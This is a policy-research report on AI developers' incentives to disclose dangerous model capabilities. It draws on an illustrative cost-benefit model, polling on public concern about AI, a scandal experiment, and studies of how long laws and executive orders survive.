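In an earlier version, de Figueiredo (2001) also found that when one group is likely to keep winning, only the weaker group insulates its programmes, because it rarely holds power and has to make the most of the times it does. As elections become more uncertain, the two groups tend to act alike, and either both insulate their programmes or neither does. The strictest and least flexible AI disclosure law might therefore come from a party that has won unexpectedly and does not expect to win again.

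Restraint on AI depends on both parties seeing some value in leaving each other's rules alone. They might see that value if both wanted a record of dangerous capabilities for national security. If one party regards disclosure rules as purely a burden on industry, the two have nothing to trade on this issue alone, although they might bargain across several issues.

Insulating a disclosure law from changes of government makes its enforcement depend less on who is in power. If courts or state officials can enforce the law even when the national government opposes it, a developer has less to gain from a friendly election result.

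### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the developer's decision. Disclosing a dangerous capability costs the developer 10. If it conceals the capability and a lenient government remains in office, there is a 0.3 chance that it has to pay a penalty of 5, so the expected penalty is 1.5. If a strict government takes over, there is a 0.5 chance of a penalty of 100, so the expected penalty is 50. With probability p of a strict successor, disclosure pays when:

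1.5(1 − p) + 50p > 10

This holds when p is above about 0.18. The lenient government gives the developer almost no reason to disclose, but a roughly one-in-five chance that this government will lose office is enough to make the developer do so. If we compared disclosure only with the current government's policy, the developer's behaviour would seem inexplicable or public-spirited.

Now suppose that the disclosure itself alarms people and raises the chance of costly new rules by 0.1. If those rules would cost the developer 80, this adds 8 to the cost of disclosing, and the condition becomes:

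1.5(1 − p) + 50p > 18

The threshold rises to about 0.34. A government can raise it further by promising to regulate only once it has strong evidence of harm, because the developer's own report may then trigger regulation. Casper and colleagues argue that demanding too much evidence before acting can make evidence harder to gather, and this is one way that could happen.

Salience affects both sides of the inequality. It can make a strict successor more likely, which favours disclosure, but it can also make an alarming report more likely to lead to new rules, which favours silence. Suppose public attention raises p, the probability of a strict successor, from 0.35 to 0.40, but also doubles the effect of a report on the chance of new rules, from 0.1 to 0.2. Before the change, disclosure was only just worthwhile. Afterwards, p would have to exceed about 0.51, so the developer stays silent.

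The example assumes that a report has the same effect under every government, which is doubtful. A strict government might write the rules without a report, and a lenient one might refuse to write them even with one, so a report would matter most to an undecided government. The example also assumes that the developer is indifferent to risk. A cautious developer would disclose at a lower p, because concealment risks a penalty of 100 while the loss from disclosure is known. This reverses Bond and Zeng's result, in which silence is the safe choice. Which result applies depends largely on whether anyone is likely to punish silence.

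To impose the later penalty, a strict government needs a law that already covered the concealment when it happened. The US Constitution forbids punishing someone under a criminal law passed after the act, and American courts presume that new civil statutes apply only to later conduct unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise. If no law covered the concealment at the time, the strict government's expected penalty falls from 50 to roughly nothing, and disclosing is not worthwhile at any value of p. The developer can wait until after the election and report the finding if a new law requires it.

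General laws may provide grounds for suing an AI company over its disclosures even where there is no AI statute. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a court allowing shareholders of BioVie, a drug developer, to pursue a fraud claim that the company's risk disclosures had been misleading. Investors in an AI company could try a similar claim under any government, but it would protect them rather than the public and would depend on what the company had told them. A disclosure statute gives a later government firmer grounds for a case, even if a lenient government barely enforced it, if the deadline for bringing the case has not passed. This is a reason to pass such a law even when its sponsors expect to lose the next election.

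### Safe harbours and confidential reports

Safe harbours that shield companies from liability lower the cost of disclosing. If liability accounts for 4 of the disclosure cost of 18 in the worked example, removing it lowers the threshold from 0.34 to 0.26.

A safe harbour can reduce disclosure where companies already disclose to avoid lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) reports that American companies told the securities regulator that the risk sections of their annual reports had grown much longer because they discourage opportunistic suits, not because shareholders find them useful. The companies wanted safe harbours so they could cut these sections, while investors wanted to keep robust disclosure. A safe harbour for AI developers should therefore protect companies from liability for what they report but not for what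 they omit.

Other safe harbours protect outside testers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) defines one as a developer's contractual commitment not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within an agreed scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would also protect testers from losing their accounts if they disclose responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer much of this by contract before any legislation passes. Protecting testers makes concealment riskier for the developer, though it does not reduce what the developer loses by disclosing. If this protection raised the chance of a penalty from 0.3 to 0.6 under the lenient government and from 0.5 to 0.8 under the strict one, the threshold would fall to 0.19.

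Suppose that confidential reporting halves the direct cost of disclosing to 5 and raises the chance of costly rules by only 0.02. The total cost is then 6.6 and the threshold is 0.11. The 0.02 increase is a generous assumption, since a confidential report can still alarm the regulator.

| Illustrative case | Cost of disclosing | Expected penalty, lenient government | Expected penalty, strict government | Disclosure pays if p exceeds |
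|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report does not affect future rules | 10 | 1.5 | 50 | 0.18 |
| Report makes costly rules more likely | 18 | 1.5 | 50 | 0.34 |
| The same, with a safe harbour for the company | 14 | 1.5 | 50 | 0.26 |
| The same, with protected outside testers instead | 18 | 3 | 80 | 0.19 |
| Confidential report | 6.6 | 1.5 | 50 | 0.11 |
| Confidential report that a strict government would publish | 6.6, or 18 under a strict government | 1.5 | 50 | 0.14 |

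More disclosure can increase risk when rivals react to it. Ding treats a safe harbour as one kind of reward for reporting and finds that a large reward can have this effect. In his example, raising the benefit of a warning from 4 to 7 increases the share of advanced laboratories that report a danger from 18 to 33 percent. But the rival then speeds up after every warning, rather than after 61 percent of them, and public warnings go from slightly reducing the overall risk of an accident to increasing it. Without an outside reward, the laboratory's warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because the laboratory shares in the damage from an accident and accepts the drawbacks of warning only if doing so makes an accident less likely.

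Adding a confidential channel at the lower reward works much better. The rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. These figures follow from parameters that Ding chose, so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it would be in practice. His model also leaves out a drawback of confidentiality. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that if nothing about a review becomes public, outsiders can't judge its quality and the developer faces no public pressure to fix the problems it found.

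A later government may also publish reports that were filed confidentially, and an AI developer would have to allow for this. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some medical devices and released 6 million previously withheld reports of adverse events, according to *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026). In the worked example, the threshold would rise only from 0.11 to 0.14 if a strict successor were certain to publish the confidential report and the developer then bore the full cost of 18. The rise is small because the same government would also punish concealment. A developer has more to fear from a government that publishes confidential reports but does little to punish companies that never filed any.

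## What polls and survey experiments show about public concern and salience

A developer that fears a stricter government after the next election is partly guessing about voters. In autumn 2026, a large majority of Americans wanted stricter rules for AI, but only about a third counted AI among the issues that mattered most to their vote. Polls measure this gap reasonably well. Researchers need experiments to learn whether an incident or a campaign could close it, and the most careful one available is about Facebook rather than AI.

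### Strong support, lower priority

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of American adults taken on 24–27 September, soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents. Ninety-one percent thought it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, and 74 percent thought it was very important. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed this. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

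In the AP-NORC survey of 8–12 October, which EconoTimes summarised, 35 percent of respondents named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) likewise reports a Gallup poll in which the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were at the top of voters' priorities.

The table orders some of the 2026 results by how close the question came to an actual vote.

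| Poll | Who answered | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | Adults | Is it important that the US establish guardrails for AI? | 91% very or somewhat important |
| Quinnipiac University, September | Adults | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if AI develops more slowly? | 86% yes |
| Fox News, May | Registered voters | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 77% extremely or very urgent |
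| Quinnipiac University, September | Registered voters | Do you prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails? | 71% yes |
| AP-NORC, October | Voters | Is AI among the most important issues for your vote? | 35% yes |

The first four questions concern AI alone, so people could agree without giving anything up. Fox News found that nearly eight in ten voters called AI regulation urgent, but they did not have to weigh it against other problems competing for the government's time. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who favoured stricter guardrails, but they were not choosing between a candidate who would regulate AI and one who would lower their electricity bill.

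Quinnipiac's question about safety standards at least mentions a drawback, slower development, but many people would not see it as one. Most adults already thought AI was developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of adults thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. A harder test would be whether people still wanted the standards if they meant higher prices or a Chinese lead.

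The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had 1,007 likely voters choose between policies instead of approving them one at a time. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, and the option of no regulation always lost. This makes it less likely that people simply approve of any AI policy a pollster mentions, but it doesn't show how they rank AI against healthcare. The institute campaigns on AI, so its wording deserves close examination, though its result agrees with those of pollsters who don't campaign on the issue.

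Even questions about the vote can exaggerate how much an issue matters. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, asked 3,917 registered voters for the Pew Research Center which issues were very important to their vote. The economy came first with 84 percent, followed by the future of democracy with 73, healthcare with 68, education with 62, immigration with 59 and foreign policy with 57. The percentages add up to 403, so the average voter called about four of the six issues very important. But in Wlezien's equation, no voter can give large weights to four issues. The 35 percent who named AI in the AP-NORC poll could also name other issues, and many of them may have based their vote on the economy.

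If even a tenth of that third of voters would change their vote over AI, they could still decide a close race between candidates who differed on it. None of these polls identifies such voters.

### Opinion since 2023

The longest useful series comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, as ChatGPT became famous. It hardly changed over the next three years, even though models became much more capable, and was 51 percent in August 2024, 50 percent in June 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026.

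This could mean that people formed their view of AI in 2023 and have kept it. But the question doesn't measure how worried someone is, so a person who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and is frightened now would give the same answer both times. The series also shows no reaction to President Trump's repeal of the federal reporting duty in January 2025. However, it is a poor test of the thermostat theory, because people could want more regulation while being just as concerned as before.

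Other measures have become more negative. Gallup's (2026) survey with Bentley University found that 47 percent of adults under 30 believed AI did more harm than good, compared with 30 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. Negative views grew in every age group, but the largest rise in the last year, 11 points, was among these young adults, who also know the technology well. A March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By September that share was 53 percent, little changed from March.

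Worry about the pace of AI seems to have been fairly steady during 2026. In a February survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 percent in the autumn. But the figure depends on the wording, and YouGov (2026) notes that a similar question in early May produced 71 percent. A difference of a few points between two pollsters is therefore weak evidence that an incident between their polls changed public opinion.

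Trends in salience are harder to establish. The 35 percent in October 2026 is a single reading, and it can't be compared with the five-country ranking of problems from June 2025, which used a different question. Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches, which show what people look up without a pollster's prompting. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked briefly in May 2023, when prominent researchers and executives signed a public statement on the risk. The first international AI safety summit that November had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Search data are volatile, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, and a single search may not reflect lasting interest. But if the pattern is right, coverage of this one death led more people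 to look up AI regulation than two years of warnings about extinction had.

### Party differences

Concern about AI is unusually bipartisan. YouGov found in late May and early June 2026 that 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. The parties differ more when a question mentions a politician. *Trump and AI* (2026), a results sheet from an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, shows this difference, though it deserves some caution because the pollster is not identified. In that poll, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, while 40 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy.

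Forty-two percent of Republicans were unsure about the president's AI policy, although virtually none were unsure about his performance as president. If he campaigned hard against AI rules, they might follow him, or they might decide he is wrong on this subject. Their present support for safety formed while he was already arguing against a slowdown, which suggests that his position has either not reached them or not persuaded them.

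Pollsters disagree about which party voters trust on AI. Quinnipiac University found that 42 percent of registered voters chose the Democrats and 29 percent the Republicans, and Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also gave the Democrats a significant advantage. But Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought either party had an edge. The results may differ partly because Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when voters volunteered it. Even so, 29 percent volunteered that answer or had no opinion, compared with 9 percent on immigration.

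The Democrats' lead on AI probably has little to do with AI. It was 13 points, close to their 12-point lead in the same poll on who should control the House. People who have not thought much about which party would handle AI better may name the party they already support. If so, the lead would shrink or reverse whenever the Democrats became unpopular, even if neither party changed its policy.

Which party holds power also affects how important people say an issue is. Kiley and colleagues found that supporters of Democratic candidates in 2026 were 9 points more likely than supporters of Republican ones to say it really mattered which party won Congress. Before the 2022 midterms, under President Biden, Republican supporters were 4 points more likely to say so. Saad found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did in 2026. If a future poll finds that Democrats rate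 AI as less important after a Democrat wins the presidency, they might be just as worried about AI as before but less alarmed about politics in general. To tell, a pollster would have to check whether AI had also fallen relative to the other issues on the list.

Opposition to data centres comes closest to affecting votes. Kiley and colleagues found that 61 percent of voters disliked elected officials who supported building them nearby, while only 8 percent liked such officials. Among Democrats, 75 percent disliked these officials, and Republicans also disliked them by 44 percent to 14. Politicians can respond to this opposition without knowing anything about dangerous capabilities. It should not be counted as support for disclosure, since a voter may object to a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity prices and have no view on system cards.

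### Opinion in other countries

In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Across the five countries, 57 percent were concerned about the effect of AI on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Forty-two percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. But Trippenbach and colleagues also cite a Eurobarometer survey in which more than 60 percent of Europeans viewed AI at work positively, although 84 percent wanted it carefully managed.

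Support for regulation can also be lower in a country where the issue is more salient. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) measured support for regulating technology companies and the salience of the issue in four countries in March 2023. Americans and Germans wanted less regulation than the British and French did, yet Americans considered the issue more important to them personally than people in the other three countries did. The public pressure for regulation would therefore appear greatest in France or Britain if judged only by support, but in the United States if judged only by salience.

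### What a scandal does to opinion

Those figures were the baseline for an experiment on whether corporate scandals work as focusing events. The polling company YouGov surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, then invited them back ten days later. The 3,986 people who completed both surveys each read one of two randomly assigned articles. The scandal article described how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained private information on up to 87 million Facebook users, and the court cases that followed. The control article was a neutral account of a well-known retailer, such as Office Depot in the United States.

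Culpepper and colleagues then measured three outcomes on five-point scales. The first was support for regulating technology companies, averaged across four questions. The second was how important the issue was to people personally, and the third was how likely they were to protest, sign a petition, contact a representative or look for more information.

Support for regulation rose in all four countries, including by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in the United Kingdom. A rise of 0.32 is equivalent to about a third of readers moving up one full point and the rest not moving. Personal importance rose more, by 0.44 points overall and 0.55 in both the United States and France. Intended political action increased in the combined sample, but the results for individual countries were statistically significant only in Germany and the United States.

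The larger effect on importance matters because support was already fairly high. If AI resembles this case, an incident would do more to make people care about rules they already want than to persuade them to want rules. But part of the rise may have come from reading about a technology company at all, since the control group read about a shop. A third group that read a neutral article about Facebook would have shown how much the scandal itself added.

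Centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article responded about as strongly as progressives who read it. The share strongly supporting regulation rose from 36 to 50 percent among centrists and conservatives and from 53 to 63 percent among progressives. These figures are changes in the same people's answers before and after, not differences from the control group, so anything else that changed between the two surveys could have contributed.

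Culpepper and colleagues attribute nearly all of the effect to anger, which the scandal article raised by 1.58 points. This conclusion is less certain than the main results because they randomly assigned the article but not the anger. An article that angers readers also teaches them facts, and separating the two effects requires assumptions that cannot be tested with this experiment. For personal importance, multiplying the reported coefficients (1.576 × 0.194) gives about 0.31 points, or 70 percent of the 0.44-point rise, though the figures may come from differently specified models. People who were less angry at technology companies beforehand reacted more strongly, which is some evidence against the idea that the article only stirred up existing critics.

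The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because the researchers measured it in the same survey in which people read the article. The scandal broke in 2018 and received heavy coverage in all four countries, yet an article about it could still move opinion five years later. Either many people had missed the original news or its effect had worn off. Each possibility suggests that one incident may not keep AI salient until the next election.

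The article also said that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may have angered people more than the data breach did. Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they included the detail because real news stories about an old scandal usually report a recent development.

For a developer deciding whether to disclose, the experiment is mainly relevant to what happens if it is caught hiding something. Culpepper and colleagues define a scandal as a transgression that is publicly revealed and draws intense, disapproving coverage. If a company hid a test result showing that its model could help make a biological weapon, and a journalist found out, that would fit the definition. Publishing the same result in the model's system card would reveal a danger but no transgression. The public might therefore be much angrier about concealment, which would make disclosure the safer choice.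 The experiment did not compare the two cases, and one that did would be more useful to AI policy than another poll on guardrails.

### Whether partisan loyalty would change the result

Culpepper and colleagues expected scandals to influence voters across party lines because technology regulation is what political scientists call a hard issue, meaning that it is complicated and most voters have not learned which side their party is on. They made an exception for scandals involving politically active chief executives. Several people who run AI companies have become political figures, so a scandal might anger mainly Democrats or mainly Republicans, depending on the company.

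Party leaders could also turn AI into an easier issue by taking opposite sides. Research that Culpepper and colleagues cite suggests that people fall back on party loyalty when they hear competing accounts of an event. The Facebook experiment gave readers only one account, but after a real AI incident the company would defend itself, and the president might call the coverage an attack on American industry.

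Researchers could test this with a party-cue experiment that describes a disclosure law to everyone, tells a randomly chosen half that President Trump opposes it, and compares Republican support in the two groups. If support fell from 75 to 70 percent, the agreement found in the polls would be robust, whereas a fall to 45 percent would mean it exists mainly because party leaders have not yet campaigned on the issue. The poll in which 42 percent of Republicans were unsure about Trump's AI policy is compatible with either result.

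### Which messages make people want to act

On 20–21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI and asked which would most and least move them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each with four randomly chosen messages, so the average respondent saw every message about three times.

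Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about extinction scored lowest overall, although they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. One message about an AI therapist that left someone doubting what was real pulled down the average for mental health. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can make the whole theme look unpopular.

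This need not contradict the Quinnipiac University poll, which found 73 percent of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can worry about extinction and still find a message about their job more compelling. The polls were also almost a year apart, and the September 2026 poll followed the warnings about rogue agents. Somebody should repeat the message test before campaigners rely on its ranking.

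The test's bigger limitation is that it had no control group. The method, maximum difference scaling, makes people rank messages against each other, so one theme will come first even if no message would persuade anyone to sign anything. The ranking could look the same whether the jobs message would lead 3 percent of people to contact a representative and the extinction message 1 percent, or the figures were 60 and 20 percent. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give reason to doubt the higher figure for jobs. Participants cared a great deal about losing work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

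Of the two themes most relevant to disclosure, weapons did moderately well and extinction did badly. A campaign about jobs and children would still have to persuade legislators that anger over those issues justified a duty to report test results on pathogens.

### Whether support for regulation means support for disclosure

The four questions in the Facebook experiment's regulation scale cover regulating technology companies in general, profiting from private information, false or harmful content, and willingness to accept fewer innovations in return for regulation. None mentions disclosure or AI. Somebody who strongly agreed with all four might want AI companies to stop collecting data but have no opinion on what they should reveal about their models.

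In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent of 1,690 adults surveyed in July supported requiring companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent review before deployment, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky system. Only 9 percent thought that rules the industry writes for itself mainly protect the public, while 43 percent thought they were mainly designed to benefit the companies.

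The public appears to favour disclosure when someone proposes it. But support for publishing test results was identical to support for independent review, which suggests that many people were approving of caution in general rather than comparing policies. The question about publication also leaves out the strongest objection, that some results could help an attacker. Respondents who heard that objection might prefer a confidential report to the government, or they might suspect it was an excuse for secrecy. The second reaction is at least plausible, since Quinnipiac University found that 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

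Pollsters could test how much people care about disclosure by asking them to choose between laws that differ at random in what a company must report, who may read it and what it costs. They could also attach the laws to candidates who differ on taxes and healthcare, to estimate roughly how many votes a candidate gains or loses by taking a position on disclosure. Until someone does this, a legislator can be fairly confident that voting for a disclosure law will not offend many voters, but has little evidence that she would lose her seat by voting against one.

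## Statistical studies of policy survival and company disclosure

Political scientists have compared thousands of laws and votes with public opinion to measure how often legislators ignore what most voters want. Others have traced how long policies last once their opponents take power, and economists have measured what companies disclose when they fear new rules. Few of these studies concern AI and none follows frontier developers, so they are most useful as base rates, meaning how often something happens in roughly comparable cases.

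### Whether laws follow majority opinion

In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein coded the results of about thirty earlier studies of opinion and policy. Opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests, and its influence remained strong after researchers accounted for interest groups, parties and elites. Salience increased that influence, although few researchers had tested this directly.

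The weakness of such a review is its choice of issues, because pollsters ask about subjects already in the news and researchers can study only those the pollsters asked about. In Faculti's *The Influence of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2022), Burstein himself suggests that most of what we know about policymaking comes from a small and unrepresentative sample of issues. *Democracy's Denominator* starts instead from hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and reports little or no relationship between opinion and policy across them.

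Both results could be right. Governments may follow public opinion on the few subjects that are widely debated and act independently of it on the rest. Whether to regulate AI is now widely debated, with several polls a month, but whether a developer must report how it uses its unreleased models is much more like the issues that pollsters never ask about.

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) studied 39 policies in all fifty states, including policies on abortion, health care and education. National polls have too few respondents in states like Wyoming to measure opinion there, so they estimated opinion among groups defined by characteristics such as age, race and education, and weighted the groups by their size in each state. State policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Salience, measured by newspaper coverage, was one of the three largest influences on whether policy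 matched opinion, along with term limits and how professional the legislature was.

Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched majority opinion half the time, but also that states where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it. Both can be true if, for example, states tend to adopt a disclosure law only once 70 percent of their people want one. States with 80 percent support would then usually have the law, and states with 60 percent usually would not. Policy would closely follow differences in opinion between states, even though most people in the 60 percent states would not get the law they want.

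*Democratic deficit on salient issues* re-examined seven health and immigration policies and found that the mismatch between state policy and majority opinion shrank somewhat between 2008 and 2014, when these issues were especially salient. States were also more likely to move towards the majority's position when the majority was large. But seven policies is a small sample, and the federal health law of 2010 gave states other reasons to change their health policies in those years.

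Newspaper coverage is also an awkward measure of salience. Journalists write about a policy when legislators are about to vote on it, so coverage may rise because a law is coming.

Matsusaka (2024) measured how often individual legislators vote with majority opinion in their districts. The study covered 4,094 roll-call votes on 32 laws in nine states where citizens can collect signatures to force a popular vote on a new law. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random voting. Opponents had gathered signatures against all 32 laws, so the figure may not hold for laws that were not challenged.

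These studies give some reason to expect more disclosure laws, because a very large majority supports publishing safety test results, but they give no reason to think such laws are inevitable.

### How long a president's orders last

Most research on the survival of executive orders treats them as a medical researcher treats patients. A common method, the Cox model, estimates the risk that an order still in force will be revoked at a given age:

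h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at age t, each x is a condition such as having a president from the other party, and each β measures how strongly that condition affects the risk. If β for an opposing president were 0.25, the risk would be exp(0.25) ≈ 1.28 times the baseline, or 28 percent higher.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, applied survival analysis to executive orders from 1937 to 2013. She expected orders signed under divided government, when the opposing party controls at least one chamber of Congress, to last longer because they tend to be more moderate. She also expected presidents to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagreed with. Her results supported the theory.

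Some of these findings have held up better than others. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected errors in the data, including 65 orders credited to the wrong revoking president, and reran the models. They could find a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect for each of the main political variables, depending on which other variables they included. The results for disagreement between the old and new presidents were the most robust. One order that President Reagan signed in 1986 accounted for about 23 percent of revocations in the original data, and most of the orders it revoked were already obsolete.

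Lowande and Poznansky therefore used a simpler measure, whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. Of the nearly 6,500 orders they studied, issued up to January 2021, 11 percent on average were revoked in that period. The probability of revocation rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president was from the other party, and by about 3 points if the order was issued under unified government. About three-quarters of orders have never been revoked.

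The average does not show that a reporting duty imposed by executive order will probably outlast a hostile president, because it covers many orders that no successor would care about and may also be out of date. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on the same subject, records that in their first year George W. Bush revoked 25 of President Clinton's orders and Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and that President Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017. On his first day in office in 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the text of a later order in Ballotpedia's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Including memoranda makes the comparison inexact, but the increase is so large that they probably don't explain all of it.

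*Between Two Fires* also bears on whether the public can protect an order. It found that between 1955 and 2013, presidents were less likely to amend or revoke earlier orders when they were unpopular or faced a hostile or united Congress. Both effects were stronger for revocations than for amendments. But the study measures general disapproval of the president, so it cannot show that voters who liked a particular order saved it. A president who is unpopular because of inflation, for example, might leave an AI order alone because he is busy.

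### Policies that outlive their repeal

Lowande and Poznansky were mainly interested in what an order does. Some orders do things that a successor can hardly reverse, such as selling land, moving equipment or releasing secrets. Others only set rules that officials must keep enforcing. Presidents eventually revoked 21 percent of the orders with hard-to-reverse results and 30 percent of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the political situation and for features such as the order's topic, length and news coverage.

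The supply of surplus military equipment to local police is an example. In 2015 President Obama ordered the recall of some kinds of equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. The Defense Department had no use for much of what came back, so it scrapped most of it. In Michigan, the National Guard blew up old armoured vehicles during target practice. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on what the police received.

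Researchers using these categories would probably put a duty to report test results among the easily reversed orders, because it requires companies to keep sending reports and officials to keep collecting them. A new president can stop future disclosures but cannot undo past ones. If officials have read that a model can help to make a pathogen, they will still know it after a change of government, and once a developer has published the result, nobody can withdraw it. A government that expects to lose office therefore has a reason to gather information quickly, though a report on last year's model will not be useful for very long.

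Lowande and Poznansky coded what orders were meant to do and assumed that officials had done it. They and a string-matching program classified the orders, and the two researchers agreed on 88.5 percent of the 200 orders in a trial. Their evidence that a new party in the White House has less effect on orders whose results are hard to reverse is weak, since the difference between these orders and others was not statistically significant. A president may revoke an opponent's order for show even when doing so changes nothing.

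### Programmes and agencies

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. They found that a programme's survival depended strongly on how much the party make-up of Congress had changed since it created the programme. A programme was less likely to survive when the party behind it had lost seats, even if the programme itself had not changed.

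According to a Niskanen Center discussion of the study, a programme in its first ten years has a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of being altered or ended, and about a 1 percent chance each year of being ended outright. Programmes that survive a decade are much more likely to continue unchanged. The discussion also cites work by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that a law's probability of repeal rises for some time after the president signs it.

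A risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 4 percent over a presidential term, compared with the 11 percent of executive orders that presidents revoked in the following term. That fits the usual view that policies made by Congress are more durable. The comparison is rough because Berry and colleagues studied spending programmes, whose recipients tend to defend them. A disclosure duty has no such recipients, and the companies that have to comply, which feel its effects most directly, may want it removed.

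Formal survival can also be misleading, as David Lewis showed in a 2002 study of how often the US government terminates its agencies. Political turnover was one of the main causes of termination, but officials usually transferred a terminated agency's functions elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it created a new board in the Department of Transportation to carry out the remaining work. Similarly, a count of terminations would include an AI testing agency that lost its name but kept its staff, and would miss one that kept its name but stopped asking developers for anything.

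### What predicts state AI bills

Researchers have more AI cases to work with in the American states. Virginia Commonwealth University counted nearly 900 AI bills proposed between 2019 and 2024, of which 142 passed. A prediction that every bill would fail would have been right 84 percent of the time, so a statistical model of which bills pass has to be more accurate than that to be of much use.

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, examined which bills states adopted and how legislators voted. They found that states made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising, and that Democrats and liberal legislators were more likely to support bills to protect consumers from harmful uses of AI. If the economic result is right, a recession could make states less likely to adopt new disclosure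 rules, even if models had become more dangerous.

The result about party is easier to believe than the one about inflation. Legislators from both parties vote on the same bill on the same day, so differences in the economy or the news cannot explain why they vote differently. But inflation rises and falls in every state at about the same time, so a period of high inflation is closer to one observation than to fifty, and anything else that happened in those years could explain the result. The study appeared in March 2024, too early to cover the bills on frontier developers that California and New York later passed.

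More recent work suggests that party matters more as the subject matures. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe how state AI policymaking, which at first appeared bipartisan, became polarised. Tech Policy Press' *The politics of AI innovation in the US states*, which used bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024, likewise describes Republicans as preferring minimal regulation to promote growth and Democrats as favouring early rules with ethical safeguards. The two parties' voters still agree about AI far more than their lawmakers do, so a change in which party controls a legislature might alter AI law even if voters' views on AI have not changed.

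Legislators also copy one another. ACLU and CNTR (2026), a civil liberties group and a research centre at Brown University, applied computational methods to 1,804 state and federal bills and found that they often borrow and refine each other's language. This matters for anyone counting bills, because ten copies of one text are not ten independent decisions. A standard correction is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

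Here n is the number of bills, m is the number of related bills in each family, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a family are. If 900 bills came in families of ten with a ρ of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 164 unrelated bills. These values of m and ρ are hypothetical, but treating copied bills as independent will make almost any finding about state AI bills look more certain than it is.

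### Companies that fear regulation

The best evidence that a regulatory threat increases disclosure comes from climate policy. Erin Reid and Michael Toffel (2009) studied which large American companies answered the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary questionnaire about greenhouse gas emissions and climate strategy. Companies were more likely to answer when a state threatened to regulate their industry or other industries, and when shareholders had filed climate resolutions against them or against other companies in their industry.

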